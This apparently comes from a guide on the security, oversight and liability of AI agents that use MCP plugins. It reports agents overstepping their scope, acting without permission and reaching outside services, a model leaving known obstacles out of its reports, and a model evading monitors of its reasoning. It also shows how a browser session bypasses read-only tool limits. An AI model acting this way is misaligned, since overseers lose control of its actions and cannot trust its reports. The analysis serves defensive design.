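An employer can limit an agent more precisely when the agent works through named tools. As in the earlier contracts drive example, the server can refuse a `delete_file` call and still allow `read_file`. It can also log each refusal. If Lina's agent makes five refused calls in a row while preparing a list of dates, an administrator has good reason to check what it is doing.

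A command line is much harder to limit in this way. One command can start a program that reads a thousand files, and the command's text may not reveal its purpose. A browser has a similar problem, because the same mouse click can open a report or delete a folder, depending on what is on the page.

Suppose Lina's employer has given the drive plugin read-only access. If her agent can also use a browser where she is logged in to the drive, it can open the drive's website and click "Delete". The agent is then using Lina's own session, with all her rights, so the plugin's read-only restriction doesn't apply.

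| Route | What the drive sees | How the employer can prevent deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Named tool | A `delete_file` call with the plugin's token | Withhold the scope or disable the tool |
| Command line | Changes to a local copy that the computer synchronises | Put the folder outside the sandbox |
| Browser | A click in Lina's session | Block the site for the agent, or remove Lina's own right to delete |

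Products have combined these routes for some time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, describes an agent with connectors, a visual browser and a terminal with limited network access. GPT-6 Astra goes further. It can operate browsers and desktop programs much as a person does, so developers don't have to build a connection for every application (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). This is useful for old software that nobody will write an MCP server for, but it also bypasses the limits a server could enforce.

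Limiting an agent to named tools doesn't guarantee that it can only do narrow tasks. A tool called `run_command` gives it the same access as a command line, and a server that allows `read_file` can't check whether a given contract is relevant to Lina's request. Bugs can also let a caller do more than intended. In the Medicare case, the agent got in through a flaw in a public interface for requesting reports.

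A refusal by one tool also gives little protection if a persistent agent can reach the same file another way. For the list of renewal dates, the employer could give the agent only the drive plugin, limited to the supplier folder, with no browser or command line. Lina could also tell the agent to leave a date blank if a contract won't open. The agent would have fewer ways to exceed its task and an acceptable way to finish it.

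### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, it sometimes continued without asking for permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe.

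The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain described the balance between stopping too early and exceeding the task as difficult, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. An agent that gives up at the first locked file is of little use to Lina, but training it to get past obstacles may also teach it to bypass those that someone put there on purpose.

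Eight days earlier, a model other than GPT-6.1 Astra was involved in a training incident, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models.

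The decision shows that staying within scope had become a condition for release, at least at OpenAI. The company hasn't published a pass mark, so outsiders can't check how strictly it applies this condition. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. By then the company had resumed the paused training, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A week later, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relayed staff accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic that some unreleased models had become harder to control. Neither company has announced a general halt to releases.

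The new model performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but is more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. It is also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, according to OpenAI's summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If Lina's agent can't open three contracts, it may leave them out of its closing message. The drive's log of refused calls is a better place to check, because the model doesn't write it.

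## Who is responsible when a plugin or agent causes harm?

Suppose Lina asks her assistant to send a client's file to Ana Ruiz, the client's finance director. The assistant calls a mail plugin, which passes the message to her firm's mail service. But the file reaches Ana Petrova, who works for a competitor of the client. Five parties had some control over what happened.

| Party | What it controls | What it could have done |
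|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model chooses tools and inputs | Train the model to ask when two people match a name |
| Assistant provider | The host software and its approval requests | Show Lina the full address and warn her that it is new |
| Plugin developer | The code behind the tool | Test that each file goes to the address in the call |
| Employer | Plugins, accounts and the mail service | Allow client files to go only to that client's addresses |
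| User | The request and the approval | Give the full address and check it before approving |

OpenAI and Anthropic each act as both model developer and assistant provider in their own products.

The party that made the mistake may not be the one that could most easily have caught it. If the plugin's code mixed up the two Anas, the approval request would have shown the right address, so checking it would not have revealed the mistake. A rule in the mail service would still have stopped the file, but only the employer could have set that rule, because it knows which addresses belong to the client.

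Lina, the employee who clicked "Allow," is the weakest safeguard. If the request named only the tool, she had nothing to check. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even when it was on their screens. Before blaming Lina, her employer should find out what the software showed her.

Even a careful approval request may not tell the user where a file will go. In November 2026, the Model Context Protocol project published a draft extension for transferring files. Under the draft, the host gets the user's approval, sends the server the file's name, type and size, and only then learns where to upload it. A malicious server could supply an address it controls. The draft recommends that hosts upload files only to approved destinations, but the project hasn't decided whether to require this. If it remains a recommendation, a host that skips the check will still comply with the extension.

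### Which records would show the cause

An investigator can compare the recipient in the records from each stage.

| Record | Lina's mistake | Model's mistake | Plugin's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lina's request | Ana Petrova | Ana Ruiz | Ana Ruiz |
| Assistant's tool call | Ana Petrova | Ana Petrova | Ana Ruiz |
| Mail service's delivery log | Ana Petrova | Ana Petrova | Ana Petrova |

The error occurred just before the first record with the wrong name. A hidden instruction in an email would leave the same pattern in the records as a mistake by the model, so the investigator also needs to know what the model had read.

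Nwodo and Garg (2026), in *Governance as Infrastructure*, list what a company should record for every MCP call:

- the person, the agent acting for them and the software it ran through
- the server, the tool and its inputs
- any handles the call created or used, and whether the caller was entitled to them
- the permission decision and the rule behind it
- the data the call touched
- the result
- a trace ID, which links records of the same task at different services

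These records would show that the assistant had opened a suspicious email, but not what the email contained. The investigator could look for the email in the mailbox. A web page is harder to check because its owner may have changed it since.

The July revision of MCP documents how to pass trace information between services. Nwodo and Garg point out that companies often record only a sample of these traces and keep them only briefly. They recommend copying the trace ID into a separate record that the company keeps for longer.

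They also advise removing or disguising sensitive inputs. If the log replaces every address with "redacted", nobody can tell whether the recipient changed. Giving each address its own consistent code would let the firm still compare recipients within its own logs. The US National Security Agency (NSA), whose guidance on MCP appears below, instead recommends logging the exact inputs and, where feasible, hashes of the results. A hash of the file would also help prove which version left the firm, without storing another copy in the log.

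Records are much less useful when every user shares one credential, because the service can't tell the users apart. Nwodo and Garg call this sharing the most corrosive practice in such systems. The team task that used Tomas's account had a similar problem.

The assistant provider and the plugin developer each hold part of the evidence, and each may want to blame the other. The employer can keep its own record of MCP calls by sending them through a gateway, which should also log any calls it blocks. The gateway can't record what a remote plugin does after receiving a call, so the employer still needs the mail service's log.

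### What the MCP project can and can't require

The MCP project publishes a specification that companies can choose whether to follow. It can't recall a faulty plugin or discipline its developer. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) includes principles on consent, privacy and tool safety. For example, a host must get the user's explicit consent before it exposes the user's data to a server or calls a tool. But the *Specification* states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

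A protocol defines messages, and a server can't verify from a message what appeared on the user's screen. A "user approved this" field wouldn't prove approval, because the host would fill it in.

The consent rules are also weaker than they look, because the specification gives "MUST" its binding technical meaning only in capital letters, and these principles use lower case. The guidelines for developers that follow use "SHOULD", which makes them recommendations.

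In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), the fund's governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of its technical direction.

Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have the final say over the Model Context Protocol. They can veto any decision by the other maintainers, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers, who vote on changes to the specification. Seats belong to individuals, not companies, which the project says is intended to "prevent capture by any single organization".

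That rule doesn't stop one company from employing the most powerful people. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that Soria Parra co-created MCP at Anthropic and that Delimarsky works there. The core maintainers include Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, and two-thirds of the core maintainers and a Linux Foundation company must approve them. However, the lead maintainers could in principle replace core maintainers who disagree.

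The open licence is another limit, because anyone may copy the specification and develop it separately. But the copy would be of little use unless other assistants and services adopted it.

### What the NSA recommends

The NSA, which gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect US national security systems, issued guidance on MCP in May 2026. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* concludes that the protocol's security depends heavily on how carefully developers implement it. The guidance is not legally binding.

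Many MCP servers have no login, or don't distinguish between permission to read and permission to delete. After a user approves a server, it can often gain new abilities without further approval. The specification leaves developers to decide when tokens expire and how to revoke them. One tool's output can become an instruction to the next. Many servers log little or nothing, and an attacker can overload some servers with long, complicated tasks.

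The NSA also warns about tools that share a name, which could send Lina's file to the wrong plugin.

The guidance gives no figures for how common these problems are. It also presents the GitHub and WhatsApp attacks as real-world issues, although researchers staged both. Still, Padilla's tests support the concern about missing logins.

The table separates what an employer can do now from what would need a common standard. The NSA proposes adding message signatures to the standard, while the other entries in the last column follow from gaps the NSA describes.

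| Problem | What an employer can do now | What would need a change to MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected or unknown servers | Choose maintained servers, install fixes, keep an inventory and scan the network for unapproved ones | Nothing |
| Tools with too much access | Use a sandbox, separate public from private data and check every input | A shared way to exchange role permissions |
| Hostile or leaking output | Check each tool's output before passing it on, and filter outgoing traffic | Nothing, though no filter catches everything |
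| Stolen tokens | Use services that issue short-lived tokens | Mandatory rules for expiry and revocation |
| Altered or repeated messages | Encrypt connections and make its own servers reject duplicates | Signatures and expiry times inside messages |
| Missing evidence | Log each call, its inputs and the identities involved | A mandatory minimum record |

Filtering outgoing traffic may not help with a remote plugin. The employer's filter can detect a file going to the plugin's server, which is expected, but not where that server sends it next. The NSA recommends a local server for private data. The filter would then also cover what that server sends out, though the server would need a sandbox.

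A signature would help settle a dispute over what the assistant sent. If the assistant signed a call naming Ana Ruiz, the plugin developer couldn't later claim to have received Ana Petrova's name. But a signature wouldn't prevent the model from choosing the wrong Ana, because the assistant would sign that call too.

The NSA wrote its guidance before the July revision of MCP. That revision removed the sessions that some of the NSA's warnings were about, and added checks to prevent one authorisation server being confused with another. But the MCP project's list of changes doesn't include message signatures, and authorisation is still optional. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* and Kale both argue that the revision leaves more of the security work to developers. Nwodo and Garg broadly agree, but note that sessions didn't always establish identity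 or permission.

Further changes will take time. Under its new schedule, the project closes each release to new features two and a half months in advance. A proposal that isn't ready by mid-January 2027 will miss the March release and wait until 28 September. Assistants and servers would then still have to adopt it.

### What contracts decide

When a business loses money, its contracts often determine who pays. The employer may have separate contracts with the assistant provider and the plugin developer. It should check whether each company may keep the client's file or train models on it, how quickly each must report a leak, and whether each must hand over its logs.

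The platform may impose strict rules on plugin developers about the same matters, but those rules are part of an agreement between the platform and the developer. Although the platform can remove a plugin that breaks them, Lina's employer may have no right to enforce them or claim compensation under them.

Limits on liability can leave most of the loss with the customer. Suppose the assistant provider's contract limits its liability to one year's fees, and the employer pays €25 a month for each of 40 users. The limit is €12,000 (40 × €25 × 12). If the misdirected file costs the employer €200,000, the employer bears €188,000 of that, even if the provider caused the whole loss.

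Open-source software may come with no promise of compensation. The MCP project generally uses the Apache License 2.0, which provides software "as is" and excludes contributors' liability as far as the law allows. A firm that uses a free plugin under similar terms should expect to bear the loss if the plugin causes harm.

### What EU law adds

If the file contains personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the most immediate concern. Lina's employer will usually be the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. The controller must report the leak to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk.

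People whose data leaked can claim compensation for financial loss or distress. A controller involved in the leak is liable unless it proves that it wasn't responsible in any way, so its records matter in court too. If several companies are legally responsible for the same damage, a victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then recover the others' shares.

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses one professionally. The company behind the assistant is therefore the provider and Lina's employer is the deployer. The Act has no special role for plugin developers, and a plugin made only of ordinary code isn't an AI system.

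The Act's strictest duties cover high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, but not normally emailing a client's file. Lina's employer could take on a provider's duties as well if it adapted a general assistant to rank applicants. For high-risk systems, the Act will require deployers to arrange human oversight and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But the Act gives the client no right to compensation, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

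The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers software that companies supply commercially in the EU. It would cover a mail plugin sold for installation on Lina's laptop, but a purely online service may fall outside it. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

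If an ordinary bug made the plugin mix up the two Anas, that reporting duty wouldn't apply, because no attacker exploited the bug. The developer might still have to report a severe incident if the bug undermined the product's ability to keep sensitive data confidential. Reporting duties do little against a developer like the one behind postmark-mcp, who added the backdoor himself.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. A contract can't remove the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

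But the directive probably wouldn't help Lina's client. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or the loss of data they don't use for professional purposes. A breach of privacy or a purely financial loss isn't enough by itself. The directive is more relevant to a health plugin whose error injures a patient. The 1985 directive still covers older products, so courts may also have to decide when a company placed a constantly updated online assistant on the market.

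### Should platforms control which plugins people use?

A platform that handles every plugin call can stop a faulty plugin for all its customers at once. Suppose a bug misdirects one file in 1,000 and customers send 50,000 files a day. If the platform blocks the plugin two hours after discovering the bug, about four more files will be misdirected, compared with about 350 if customers have to remove the plugin themselves and take a week.

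Removing a plugin from the catalogue may leave installed copies working, so the platform also needs a way to block their calls. Central control therefore works best for plugins that can't operate without the platform.

The same power lets a platform decide which competitors reach its users. OpenAI reviews outside companies' plugins while offering its own. Microsoft controls how other companies' agents connect to Outlook and also sells Copilot Cowork. Either company could easily cite security as a reason to block a rival, and outsiders would find the claim hard to check because companies often keep the details of a flaw secret until they have fixed it. These arrangements don't show that either company has blocked a rival unfairly.

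A platform could suspend a dangerous plugin immediately but give its developer the evidence and a prompt appeal to someone who doesn't work on a product that competes with the plugin. It could also let employers install plugins from other sources, but employers would then do more of the checking.

An open protocol gives a rejected developer some protection, because the developer can offer the same MCP server to users of another assistant. However, the developer's existing customers may not want to switch assistants to keep using the server.
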